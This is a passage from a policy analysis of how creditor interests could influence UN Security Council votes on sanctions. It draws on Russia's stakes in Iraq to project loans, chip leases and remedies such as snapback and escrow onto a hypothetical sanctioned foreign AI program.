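There is less evidence on sanctions and vetoes. *Explaining the Imposition of the UN Arms Embargoes* finds that mass killing makes the Council more likely to ban arms sales to a country, but the effect depends on the country's arms trade with some of the permanent members. *The voting behaviour of the permanent members of the UNSC*, a bachelor's thesis by van Nieukerke (2021), finds that more bilateral trade significantly increased the chance of a veto. That matches the creditor explanation, but the thesis is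 a short student project and deserves little weight.

The studies of recorded votes are also limited because Council members usually negotiate in private and bring a text to a vote only when they expect it to pass. Chiou, Hug and Høyland therefore studied which members sponsored peacekeeping resolutions in *Sponsoring Resolutions on Civil Wars in the UN Security Council* (2018). They found that the effects of the usual explanatory factors varied considerably between members, so an average for the whole Council may be a poor guide to Russia.

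Cause is even harder to establish for permanent members. *The Geoeconomics of Imports* (2026) uses the rotation of elected members onto the Council to test whether states use trade as a diplomatic tool. Russia never leaves the Council, so researchers cannot check whether its trade with Iraq, or Iraq's generosity towards it, changes when it has no vote to offer.

A data set of votes would also leave out Russia's strongest act of opposition to the sanctions policy, its 2001 veto threat. The official record for June and July of that year shows only that Russia voted with the rest of the Council to extend the oil-for-food programme.

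## How financial claims on a sanctioned AI program could affect a permanent member's vote

Russia's stakes in Iraq came from oil and arms sales. A permanent member could acquire similar stakes in artificial intelligence if a state's or company's AI program owed money to the member's government, banks or firms. The Security Council might restrict that program before it repaid the debt, for example by cutting off its chips or blocking its payments.

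This section is a projection, since no such case has occurred. It draws on the Iraqi precedent and on loans and contracts that companies signed or negotiated in 2025 and 2026 for ordinary commercial reasons. The UN has not sanctioned any of the companies named below, and their contracts serve only as examples of the forms a claim could take.

### Where UN action on AI stands

By early December 2026, the Security Council had adopted no sanctions aimed at an AI program. A December 2017 resolution bans sales of machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips, to North Korea, but the Council adopted it in response to a missile test.

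UN talks on AI are at a much earlier stage. In a Council debate on 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Council can act against any threat to international peace without such a framework, but it would have no agreed standard for judging whether a program had complied.

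The main restrictions on AI programs today are national. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it can change those limits without a UN vote. The Security Council could not sanction an American or Chinese AI company, because the company's home country would veto the resolution. The realistic case is therefore a program in a country without a veto, with data centres paid for partly with money from permanent members.

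### The forms a claim could take

A government can lend a foreign buyer the money to buy its exporters' goods, or guarantee another lender's loan by promising to repay it if the buyer does not. The US does this through its Export-Import Bank (EXIM), which approved a $66 million guarantee for a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire (EXIM, 2026). The guarantee is small, and the centre will run government services, not train advanced AI models.

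Much larger loans may follow. EXIM has launched an initiative to finance American AI exports and expects it to unlock "potentially billions". Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) reports that foreign AI data centres could receive direct loans or long-term guarantees. The Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* gives the bank's overall limit as $135 billion, and The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts the unused part at more than $100 billion. If sanctions stopped a borrower from repaying such a loan, the US government would bear the loss while also holding a vote on those sanctions.

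Programs can also lease their chips. In February 2026 the American investment firm Apollo supplied $3.5 billion of debt for a fund that was buying $5.4 billion of AI chips and leasing them to SpaceX, which had just acquired the AI company xAI. The fund's investors put up the other $1.9 billion. The debt has a fixed interest rate of 7.375 per cent and matures in February 2031 (Apollo, *VCI Asset Holdings 2*). On 10 August the chip designer Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with Apollo and five other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for computing infrastructure (Apollo, 2026).

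A long-term computing contract creates a financial claim without a sale of chips. The customer promises to rent capacity for years, and the data centre's owner borrows against those payments. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee as much as $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease computing power from a planned site in Ohio.

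Banks from other permanent members take part in such deals. In June 2026 Apollo (2026) announced a $35 billion financing that would supply the AI company Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity. The French bank BNP Paribas was one of the arrangers. A French bank could come to hold a claim on a foreign AI program through a deal like this, although arrangers often sell loans on to other investors, so BNP Paribas's role does not show how much it is owed.

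Governments can also own shares in AI infrastructure. In 2024 MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates, joined BlackRock and Microsoft in a partnership to finance data centres. The Emirates have no veto in the Security Council, but the United States does, and in August 2025 its government agreed to buy about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

Finally, a government can earn money from sales that it restricts. In January 2026 the United States began to consider individual licences to export the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China, and it charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chips passed through the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full price, the US Treasury collected about $600 million. Nvidia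 then stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason.

Under an earlier, less formal arrangement, American officials said in 2025 that they expected 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from the H20, a less powerful chip, but by late August they had published no rule requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025).

### Which way each stake would push a vote

Most of these arrangements would become claims payable after sanctions end, like Lukoil's contract and Iraq's debt, but some would produce income while sanctions are in force, as the oil-for-food trade did.

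| Stake | Type | Likely pressure on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Export credit or state loan | Claim payable after sanctions | Against imposing sanctions; for lifting them while the borrower can still pay |
| Chips on credit or lease | Claim payable after sanctions | The same, or for an exemption that lets the owner take the chips back |
| Long-term computing contract | Claim payable after sanctions | The same, but weak if the data centre can find another customer |
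| Government shareholding | Claim payable after sanctions | Against anything that lowers the company's value |
| Revenue from licensed chip sales | Income under sanctions | For restrictions with exceptions; against both a total ban and a complete lifting |
| Business taken from the restricted program | Income under sanctions | For keeping the sanctions |

Restrictions on chips can also create business for foreign data centres, since a company that cannot import advanced chips may rent them abroad and pay more because it lacks alternatives. On 16 November 2026 the United States issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as places where Nvidia could lose customers. If a UN measure restricted chip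 imports but still allowed remote rental, the countries that hosted such data centres would have a reason to keep the measure and oppose closing that loophole.

A permanent member could hold several of these stakes at once, as Russia did in Iraq. Its banks might want a foreign program's debts repaid, while its own AI companies might benefit from sanctions that keep that program out of the market.

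### How quickly chips lose value

The value of a loan secured on chips depends on how long the chips can earn money, which is in dispute. Figures in Fortune (2026) suggest they can do so for about three years. Nvidia's H100 chip earned $36,000 in its second year of use but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, after costs.

Lenders to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, assumed the chips would last twice as long. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *The Second Contract* that their agreements write the chips down to zero in equal steps over six years. One argument for a long life is that better software has made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new, according to research that Fortune (2025) summarised in December. Another is that older chips can run finished AI models after they have become too slow to train new ones. Princeton CITP accepts in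 *AI Chip Lifespans* that this could justify five or six years if enough buyers want the older chips.

Demand may be too weak to support that argument. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of supply, though a few weeks of falling rental rates do not establish how long a chip will last.

### A hypothetical loan of $20 billion

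Suppose a lender in a permanent member state lends $20 billion to a foreign AI program, and UN sanctions soon stop all payments. A loan of this size is plausible. In October 2025, Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia to invest in Musk’s xAI as part of US$20bil funding* described a funding plan that included up to $12.5 billion of debt, and Brush and colleagues report that new financing vehicles could borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time.

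The hypothetical loan, like the debt in the xAI plan, is backed by the chips and not by the company, so the lender can recover no more than the chips are worth when sanctions end. At the ratio in Apollo's February loan, $20 billion of debt would help buy about $30.9 billion of chips. The table ignores interest and assumes that the chips lose the same amount of value each year.

| Length of sanctions | Life of the chips | Value of the chips at the end | Lender recovers | Lender loses |
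|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years | $25.7 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| 3 years | 6 years | $15.4 billion | $15.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 5 years | 6 years | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion | $14.9 billion |
| 1 year | 3 years | $20.6 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| 3 years | 3 years | Nothing | Nothing | $20 billion |
| 5 years | 3 years | Nothing | Nothing | $20 billion |

The chips cover the whole loan for a little over two years if they last six years, and for about one year if they last three.

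The vote model used for Russia can turn these sums into an incentive. There is no oil contract or special trade to count here, so it reduces to:

G = q × R − P

R is what the lender gains if its government gets the outcome it wants. As before, q is the added chance of that outcome and P is the cost of opposition. The calculation sets P at $400 million, close to what Russia would have lost in the earlier example from slightly worse terms on its own foreign debt. It also assumes that the government counts the lender's loss as its own, as it would if the state had made the loan.

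The result depends on whether the Council is voting to lift or impose sanctions. For a vote to lift them, the calculation uses a q of 10 percentage points, the favourable figure in the Russian case. For a vote to impose them, q is 100 points if the resolution would otherwise pass, because one veto defeats it.

| Vote | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| To lift sanctions after this long, six-year chips | +$1.6 billion | +$1.1 billion | +$0.1 billion |
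| To lift sanctions after this long, three-year chips | +$1.6 billion | −$0.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| To impose sanctions expected to last this long, six-year chips | −$0.4 billion | +$4.2 billion | +$14.5 billion |
| To impose sanctions expected to last this long, three-year chips | −$0.4 billion | +$19.6 billion | +$19.6 billion |

The lender's interest in lifting sanctions fades as the chips age, and may vanish within three years. But the longer it expects sanctions to last, the more interest it has in preventing them. A government acting for its country's lenders would therefore do best to oppose sanctions before they are imposed.

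The penalties for a veto at the start could be far higher than $400 million, especially if other states thought the program was dangerous. If chips last six years and sanctions are expected to last three, a veto would lose money once the penalties exceeded $4.6 billion.

Several features of real loans would change these results:

- **The borrower's other income.** If the borrower had to repay from all its revenue, the debt would not shrink with the chips. At 7.375 per cent interest it would grow to $28.5 billion after five years, and the lender would be in much the same position as Russia was with Iraq. At the 7 cents on the dollar that Russia recovered, it would receive about $2 billion.
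- **A private lender.** A government that taxed bank profits at 25 per cent would lose at most $5 billion in revenue if the whole loan failed. If it counted only that loss, its gain from pressing to lift sanctions would fall to $0.1 billion after one year and disappear by the third.
- **A guarantee from the chip supplier.** According to Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*, Nvidia has promised that chips leased under its $500 billion plan will keep at least 25 per cent of their original value. Brush and colleagues quote the company's chief executive more loosely, as saying that it may support "up to 25% of an opportunity". If such a guarantee paid out during sanctions, the lender would be sure of about $7.7 billion whatever the Council did. The supplier would bear that loss, and the supplier's government would acquire the stake.

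### Oil in the ground and chips in a data centre

The oil at West Qurna-2 was still there when Lukoil began commercial production in 2014. Waiting made the profits less valuable, but in the earlier illustration a three-year delay reduces the contract's value by only about a quarter. Even before discounting, the same delay halves the value of chips that last six years and leaves chips that last three years worthless. An AI creditor therefore could not spend a decade trying to get sanctions lifted, as Russia did.

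Chips have one advantage over oil fields in that a lender may be able to repossess them. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) explains that the lenders behind a $5 billion loan to xAI in 2025 have the right to take over its computing cluster near Memphis and rent it to other companies until they recover their money. Lukoil and the Russian Finance Ministry had no comparable right in Iraq.

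That right would be worth much less under sanctions. A lender could hardly take over a data centre inside a hostile country, and if the cluster stood elsewhere, the UN measure might freeze it. McNulty adds that about 9 per cent of such chips fail each year and that keeping a cluster running depends on staff who know that particular cluster. A lender that did take possession might therefore be unable to move or operate the machines.

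Short delays also matter more because AI develops quickly. Russia's veto threat in the summer of 2001 held up the goods list for ten months, but Iraq could do little new in that time. A company can train an advanced AI model in a few months and then copy it to other computers. Cutting off the supply of new chips after that would not take the model away.

A creditor could profit from the same delay. If the hypothetical borrower repaid its $20 billion in equal instalments over five years at 7.375 per cent, it would pay about $4.9 billion a year. Over ten months of argument in the Council, the lender would collect about $4.1 billion in cash in place of a claim on ageing chips. Its government could prolong the argument without casting a veto by repeatedly asking for changes to the text.

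### Why such stakes might matter little

The United States and China lead in AI, and both would judge a UN measure mainly by how it affected their military and commercial rivalry. Their recent decisions about chips suggest that neither puts trade first. The American government issued its rules of 16 November even though they could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies reported by Technopolis News. That is two to three times the hypothetical loan, although it is revenue, not profit, and Nvidia expected other customers to make up for it.

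China made a similar choice as a buyer. Its AI companies were short of computing power, yet it withheld approval for large-scale imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. A government willing to leave its own companies short of chips is unlikely to change a Security Council vote over an unpaid loan.

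The sums are also small for rich countries. Iraq's $8 billion debt to Russia was about a fifth of Russian federal spending in 2000, whereas a $20 billion loan is roughly 0.3 per cent of annual US government spending. Private investors would bear most of the loss on most AI loans, and they can spread their risk across many borrowers and charge more for lending in countries that might face sanctions.

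The Iraqi case offers little support for the theory that financial claims sway a creditor's vote, even when the sums are large. The Soviet Union voted for the embargo in 1990 although Iraq owed it about $5 billion and would obviously stop paying. Russia later accepted the American goods list and Resolution 1441 despite Iraqi pressure. If a government fears that an AI program could help build weapons or escape human control, it has a stronger reason to vote for sanctions than Russia had over Iraq.

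### Why they could still decide a vote

Britain, France and Russia are further behind in AI than the United States and China and have less to gain from holding back somebody else's program, but they have the same veto. If a government thinks the danger is real but uncertain, and its banks have lent heavily to the program, those loans could decide its vote. The first vote, on whether to impose sanctions, matters most because that government could block them alone. The Soviet vote of 1990 is a weaker guide than it seems, since Iraq had just invaded a neighbour, while an AI program might so far have only alarmed experts in other countries.

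Rivalry and debt may also both lead a permanent member to protect the same program. EXIM presented its guarantee in Côte d'Ivoire as a way to displace Chinese competition. If the great powers lend to foreign AI programs to win allies, each will have the most money at stake in the programs it already wants to protect. It would then be hard to separate the financial motive from the strategic one, but the debt would still make a compromise more expensive.

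Companies can influence policy even during a rivalry between states. The United States eased its export limits on Nvidia's H200 chip after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the company's head at the time, and a tariff gave the government a share of the proceeds. The sales lasted less than a year, which shows how weak the arrangement was, but in that time Nvidia shipped billions of dollars of advanced chips to its government's main rival. A temporary exception may be enough for a program that can train a new model in months.

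A member's financial stake can also change a resolution's terms without deciding whether it passes. In 2002 Russia dropped its opposition to the goods list while the United States was releasing Russian contracts. A permanent member with claims on an AI program could ask for a similar concession, such as an exemption for existing leases or permission for the program to keep renting out its computers to pay its debts. Each request might look reasonable but could exempt the computers that worried the Council.

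A debt would probably not change the vote of the United States or China if that country saw the program as a serious threat or an important ally. But it could well change the vote of a permanent member that was owed billions and cared less about the outcome, particularly before sanctions began.

### Creditors and inspections

A creditor wants a borrower that can pay, so it may not want a weak UN policy. A program that breaks the rules may lose its chip supplies, customers and access to banks. If inspectors could certify that the program was safe, the creditor might get its money back years earlier. In 2002, British intelligence thought Moscow saw the return of inspectors to Iraq in a similar way.

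Lenders already have commercial reasons to keep track of chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell chips bought with the loans. A lessor that still owns the chips may be responsible for complying with export controls, and Pinsent Masons advises companies to settle that question in the lease. Lenders and lessors would both gain from a UN inspection that confirmed where the chips were, so a government acting for them might vote for one.

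A creditor government's support for inspections would depend on what the inspectors could do. Checking serial numbers and electricity use would cost the lender nothing. Stopping a training run, or switching off a data centre for six months while experts examined a model, would cut off the income that repays the loan. In the hypothetical case, six months without payments would delay about $2.5 billion. The government would tend to favour inspections that let the computers keep running, even if only a pause could make the program safe.

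## Voting and debt rules that could weaken the effect of such stakes

A creditor government can do most to protect a sanctioned program when its vote alone decides the outcome. States can write rules that reduce the weight of that vote or the amount of money the government has at risk. UN law already contains a few such rules, and in September 2025 France, Germany and Britain used the most ambitious one, snapback, against Iran.

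### What a deadlock does

The Iraq sanctions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force until the Security Council agreed to lift them, and Russia could not end them with its veto. When sanctions expire unless the Council renews them, a permanent member can end them by vetoing the renewal, as Russia did with the UN sanctions on Mali in 2023.

| Rule | Result of a deadlock | Whose veto it favours |
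|---|---|---|
| Sanctions last until the Council lifts them | Sanctions stay | A member that wants to keep them |
| Sanctions lapse unless the Council renews them | Sanctions end | A member that wants to end them |
| Relief continues until the Council withdraws it, as in Russia's 2001 draft on Iraq | Relief stays | A member that wants relief |
| Relief comes with snapback | Sanctions return after a complaint | A member that wants them back |

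The earlier model of Russia's gain can be used to estimate roughly how much it mattered that the sanctions continued by default. With the favourable inputs, opposing the Iraq sanctions was worth $350 million to Russia, assuming that its opposition raised the chance of lifting them by 10 percentage points. If the sanctions had needed renewal, a Russian veto would have ended them for certain, and the same inputs give a gain of about $3.8 billion. To prevent a veto, the United States would have had to offer or threaten something on that scale. With the unfavourable inputs, Russia would have lost about $900 million by ending the sanctions, mostly in oil-for-food trade, and would have had a commercial reason to renew them.

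If sanctions on an AI program lasted until the Security Council voted to lift them, no creditor government could end them alone. But a creditor could still veto the sanctions when they are first proposed, which is when its veto is strongest. The rule would also let a rival power keep sanctions on a program that has complied, perhaps to protect its own AI companies. The Council could instead let the sanctions end once inspectors certify compliance, but creditor governments would then have a strong reason to pressure the inspectors.

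### How snapback works

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments wanted a way to restore the UN sanctions that Russia and China could not veto. The Council provided one in Resolution 2231, which the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces in full:

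1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member has submitted one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.
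4. The complaining state can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the issue is resolved.

Normally the Council would vote on whether to impose sanctions, and Russia could block them. Under the Iran snapback, it votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France can block that. Russia and China gave up their veto over the return of the Iran sanctions when they voted for Resolution 2231, under an arrangement that would end on 18 October 2025 if nobody had used it.

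The Council also tried to limit the damage to companies that had done business with Iran in the meantime. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to earlier contracts if carrying them out was consistent with the deal and the old sanctions resolutions. This protection was narrow because it excluded contracts for anything the old resolutions banned. People and companies whose assets the UN had frozen could still make payments due under earlier contracts, under certain conditions. Some of Iran's creditors therefore had less to fear from snapback than Russia had from the Iraq embargo, which stopped all repayment.

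### The snapback of September 2025

France, Germany and Britain sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a text submitted by South Korea, its president that month. Only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported continuing sanctions relief for Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). Nine members voted against. The text was five votes short of adoption, so the Western powers would have won even without their vetoes.

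A week later Russia and China proposed extending the relief by six months to leave time for diplomacy, and the Council voted that down too. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September, so some accounts give the date as the 28th.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, denied that any snapback had taken place and called attempts to revive the old resolutions "null and void", RFE/RL (2025) reported. The *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, a New York research group, sets out the legal dispute. Russia and China say the three European states had no standing to trigger the mechanism and did not follow the procedure. In their view, all the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. The Europeans and most of the Council say the notification was valid and the old sanctions are back in force. The UN Secretariat has also treated them as restored, according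 to the United Nations.

A similar dispute over snapback arose in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger it two years after leaving the deal and most of the Council refused to accept that the country was still a participant.

### Enforcement after the snapback

The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and restrict Iran's missile programme. They also revived a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Both bodies depend on agreement among Council members, which Russia and China have refused to give.

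The committee has no chair because the dispute has stopped the Council from assigning its committee chairs for 2026. In March 2026 the United States, as that month's Council president, held a briefing on the committee's work despite objections from Russia and China. It won the vote on the agenda by eleven to two, and the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The briefing left the committee still without investigators. In April Russia and China apparently rejected the UN's candidates for the panel and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list.

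The Iran sanctions panel's mandate, unlike the sanctions, had an end date, so Russia and China could veto its extension even though snapback had removed their veto over the sanctions. The mandate was due to lapse on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States proposed another year, and on 17 September eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that the panel had never had any members because appointing them required consensus.

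Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). A US government editorial repeats the more specific allegation that Russia supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored sanctions. The United States is hardly neutral, having gone to war with Iran the following month. But if the allegation is true, Russia, a permanent member, protected its business with Iran by keeping investigators away.

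Britain's ambassador says UN sanctions on Iran are "binding on every Member State" (Newsroom America, *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force Despite Panel*, 2026). Governments that agree can still freeze assets and seize cargo. France is considering ways to keep enforcing the sanctions, and one option is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments formed after Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence but cannot make Russia or China act on it.

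Snapback has not brought Iran back into compliance either. The International Atomic Energy Agency has been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium, last estimated at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. The voting rule did not cause this, since the agency lost track of the uranium after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the snapback. However, Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments under the deal. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions under snapback, but they can still ignore them.

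### Snapback for Iraq and for AI

One American objection to lifting the oil ban on Iraq in the late 1990s was that Russia could veto its return. Snapback would have answered that objection. The 120-day suspensions in Resolution 1284 also addressed it, but they were no use to an oil investor. Under snapback, Lukoil could have worked at West Qurna-2 until somebody complained, and would then have had about 30 days' warning that the ban could return. Neither mechanism would have persuaded American officials who wanted the sanctions to last as long as Saddam Hussein was in power.

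Snapback can also only restore sanctions that were imposed earlier, so it wouldn't work on an AI program that has never been under sanctions. The Council could solve this by adopting sanctions when states first conclude an AI agreement and suspending them immediately. Governments would then give up their veto before they knew which program would break the rules or whose banks would have lent to it, which is probably the best time to ask a future creditor for its consent.

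A snapback provision may be hard to secure again. The Security Council stated in Resolution 2231 that the Iran deal should not set a precedent for any other state. Russia and China will presumably be slower to accept another such provision after seeing snapback used over their objections.

An AI agreement could at least avoid the weaknesses that Russia and China used over Iran. A neutral official could appoint the inspectors, their mandate could last as long as the sanctions, and the committee's chair could rotate automatically. A thirty-day deadline might also be too long, since a company could copy a trained model to computers abroad in that time. But a shorter deadline would leave less time to check whether the complaint was true, which a rival could exploit by making a false accusation.

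### The duty to abstain

The UN Charter bars some interested members from voting. Under Article 27(3), a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under a related provision on regional arrangements. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) quotes the principle behind this rule, that no member should be "party, judge and jury at the same time".

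The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain from voting does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, under which the Council imposes sanctions. *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, describes the duty as essentially worthless as a result, because under Chapter VI the Council can do little more than call on states to settle their differences.

The UN Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting would not have affected Russia's vote on the Iraqi embargo. The rule covers decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, mainly under Chapter VI, while the embargo and the decisions to keep or lift it all fell under Chapter VII. Russia could also have argued that it was a creditor of Iraq and not a party to the dispute over Iraqi weapons. Council members have discussed whether the duty to abstain should extend to states that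 give one side substantial support, or that have an "intimate connection" with an issue, but have never settled the question.

Even where the duty clearly applies, members mostly ignore it. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and one scholar's count of sixteen violations between 1952 and 1990. Argentina was the last member to invoke the rule when declining to vote, in 1960, after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory. When Russia vetoed a resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member raised the rule. The other permanent members may have feared having it applied to them later.

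Permanent members would have more to fear from an abstention rule that covered economic interests. France, Britain and the United States jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, when all three had strong economic ties with South Africa. They argued that punishing its government would be counterproductive. Extending the duty to abstain to votes on sanctions would require a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

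Liechtenstein and thirteen other states tried a more modest approach in March 2026, when they circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that would define "party to a dispute" and call on the Council to respect the rule, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Assembly cannot bind the Council on this, but a clear definition would make violations more embarrassing.

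The duty to abstain could have some use in an AI agreement. Some lawyers argue that the Council acts under Chapter VI when it decides whether to investigate an alleged breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. If an AI agreement sent complaints to the Council in the same way, an accused permanent member might have to abstain from the vote on whether to investigate. A permanent member whose banks had only lent money to the accused program probably would not have to abstain, unless the agreement required it.

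### The right to consult under Article 50

The Charter's drafters foresaw that sanctions would hurt countries other than the target. Article 50 gives any state with "special economic problems" from carrying out the Council's measures the right to consult the Council about a solution, but it does not promise any money.

Twenty-one states, including Jordan, India and Poland, applied for help because of the embargo on Iraq. The Council passed their requests to the sanctions committee, which recommended that other governments and international institutions assist them. The right to apply for help was of little use to Russia, which could bring up its losses at any Council meeting anyway, and no fund could have paid even a small part of the $22.7 billion it said it had lost.

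An AI agreement would need such a fund, or at least a formula for sharing losses, for this right to affect anyone's vote. Compensating lenders from rich countries would be harder to justify than compensating Jordan, which lost trade with a neighbour on which its economy depended, because the lenders would have chosen the risk and charged interest for it.

### Disclosure and a freeze on new loans

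States could also reduce the stakes themselves. They could start with a public register of what foreign AI programs owe each government and the lenders it guarantees. Other members could then see what a government stood to lose when it objected to a resolution.

Disclosure would have made less difference over Iraq than one might expect, because newspapers reported on Russia's debt and oil contracts throughout, and the Russian foreign minister openly cited Russian trade when he threatened a veto in 2001. Iraq's oil allocations to politicians were secret, but nobody would have registered those voluntarily. AI loans would be hard to follow because banks sell them on and suppliers guarantee them, so a register would have to show who bears the final loss as well as who arranged the deal.

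A freeze on new lending would stop a stake from growing during a dispute. Once a member alleged a violation, nobody could lend to the program, sell it chips on credit or sign contracts with it until inspectors reported.

A ban on signing contracts would have mattered a good deal in Iraq's case. The Soviet-era debt was older than the embargo, but Lukoil signed the West Qurna-2 contract more than six years into it. If the Council had declared void any agreement due to begin only after sanctions ended, Iraq would have had much less to promise. It could still have rewarded its friends through the oil-for-food programme.

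With AI, lenders who expected a complaint might hurry to lend before it came. A rival could also make a weak accusation to cut off a competitor's money, so the freeze should probably end after a few months unless inspectors find evidence. A lender that has financed a half-built data centre may have good reason to put in more money, because the building is worth little unfinished. A strict freeze would make that lender a determined opponent of the complaint.

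### Payment into escrow

Under an escrow rule, the program would keep paying its debts after a complaint, but into an account that neither it nor its creditors controlled. The creditors would get the money if inspectors cleared the program. If the Council imposed sanctions, the account would stay closed until the Council lifted them.

Escrow would remove the reward for delay. In the earlier example of a $20 billion loan, the lender collected about $4.1 billion during ten months of argument in the Council. With escrow, it would collect nothing until the argument ended, so its government would want a quick decision, though still a favourable one.

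Iraq's oil money went into a UN escrow account that paid nothing to old creditors. If the Council had reserved 5 per cent of the $64.2 billion in oil sales for them, Russia's share, at about 7 per cent of Iraq's foreign debt, would have been around $220 million. That is a quarter of what Russia settled for in 2008, but it would have come years earlier. However, paying it out while the sanctions lasted would have given Russia another form of income under sanctions.

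An AI program could defeat the arrangement by refusing to pay. Iraq had to use the UN account because it could not legally export oil otherwise. A program that sold computing or AI services to customers in its own country would not face that pressure, and its chips would keep losing value during a legal dispute.

### Buying out the creditor

The most direct remedy is to guarantee the creditor's claim. A fund would promise to buy the loan at a set price if the Council imposed sanctions, so the lender's government would not have to worry about repayment when it voted.

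In 2002 the United States refused to guarantee Russia's claims on Iraq. The debt could have been cheap to buy, since $8 billion of Iraqi debt was worth roughly $700 million at the US Treasury's later valuation of about 9 cents on the dollar. Based on the earlier illustration, the West Qurna-2 contract might have added $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion to the cost. Russia would certainly have asked for more. A guarantee also would not have addressed Iraq's threat to stop buying Russian goods, which seems to have mattered more than the debt in 2001.

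The payment must not depend on how the government votes. If the fund paid only for a "yes", it would be buying the vote, and other creditors would learn to hold out for an offer.

Compensation can also encourage the lending that causes the problem. Suppose a lender can earn 4 per cent on a safe one-year loan or 7.375 per cent on a loan to an AI program. If sanctions came, it would lose everything that the guarantee did not cover. The table shows how likely sanctions would have to be before the safe loan became the better choice:

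| Share of the loan that the guarantee repays | Chance of sanctions at which the safe loan becomes better |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| 25% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 12.3% |
| 100% | 45.8% |

With a full guarantee, the lender would finance a program that had an almost even chance of ending up under sanctions. The fund could limit this by covering only loans registered before any complaint, making the lender bear part of the loss, and charging higher premiums for riskier borrowers. But each limit leaves the lender with more at stake in the vote. An 80 per cent guarantee on a $20 billion loan, for example, leaves $4 billion uncovered.

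### Who would decide under an AI agreement

Governments have not yet agreed on the common baselines for AI that the UN secretary-general requested in November 2026, or on who would vote on a breach.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to check compliance. If the coalition decided on enforcement itself, Britain, France and Russia, the permanent Security Council members whose votes a loan seems most likely to sway, could not veto its decisions. The coalition could still do little about a program that Washington or Beijing wanted to protect for financial or other reasons.

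A coalition could also adopt its own conflict-of-interest rule without amending the UN Charter. For example, it might bar a member from voting if its government and banks were owed more than a set share of its national income. A loan of $20 billion is nearly 1 per cent of Russia's annual output but less than a tenth of 1 per cent of America's, so the threshold would largely determine which countries the rule affected. Only the Security Council could make the resulting sanctions binding on every country, and a creditor with a permanent seat could veto them there.
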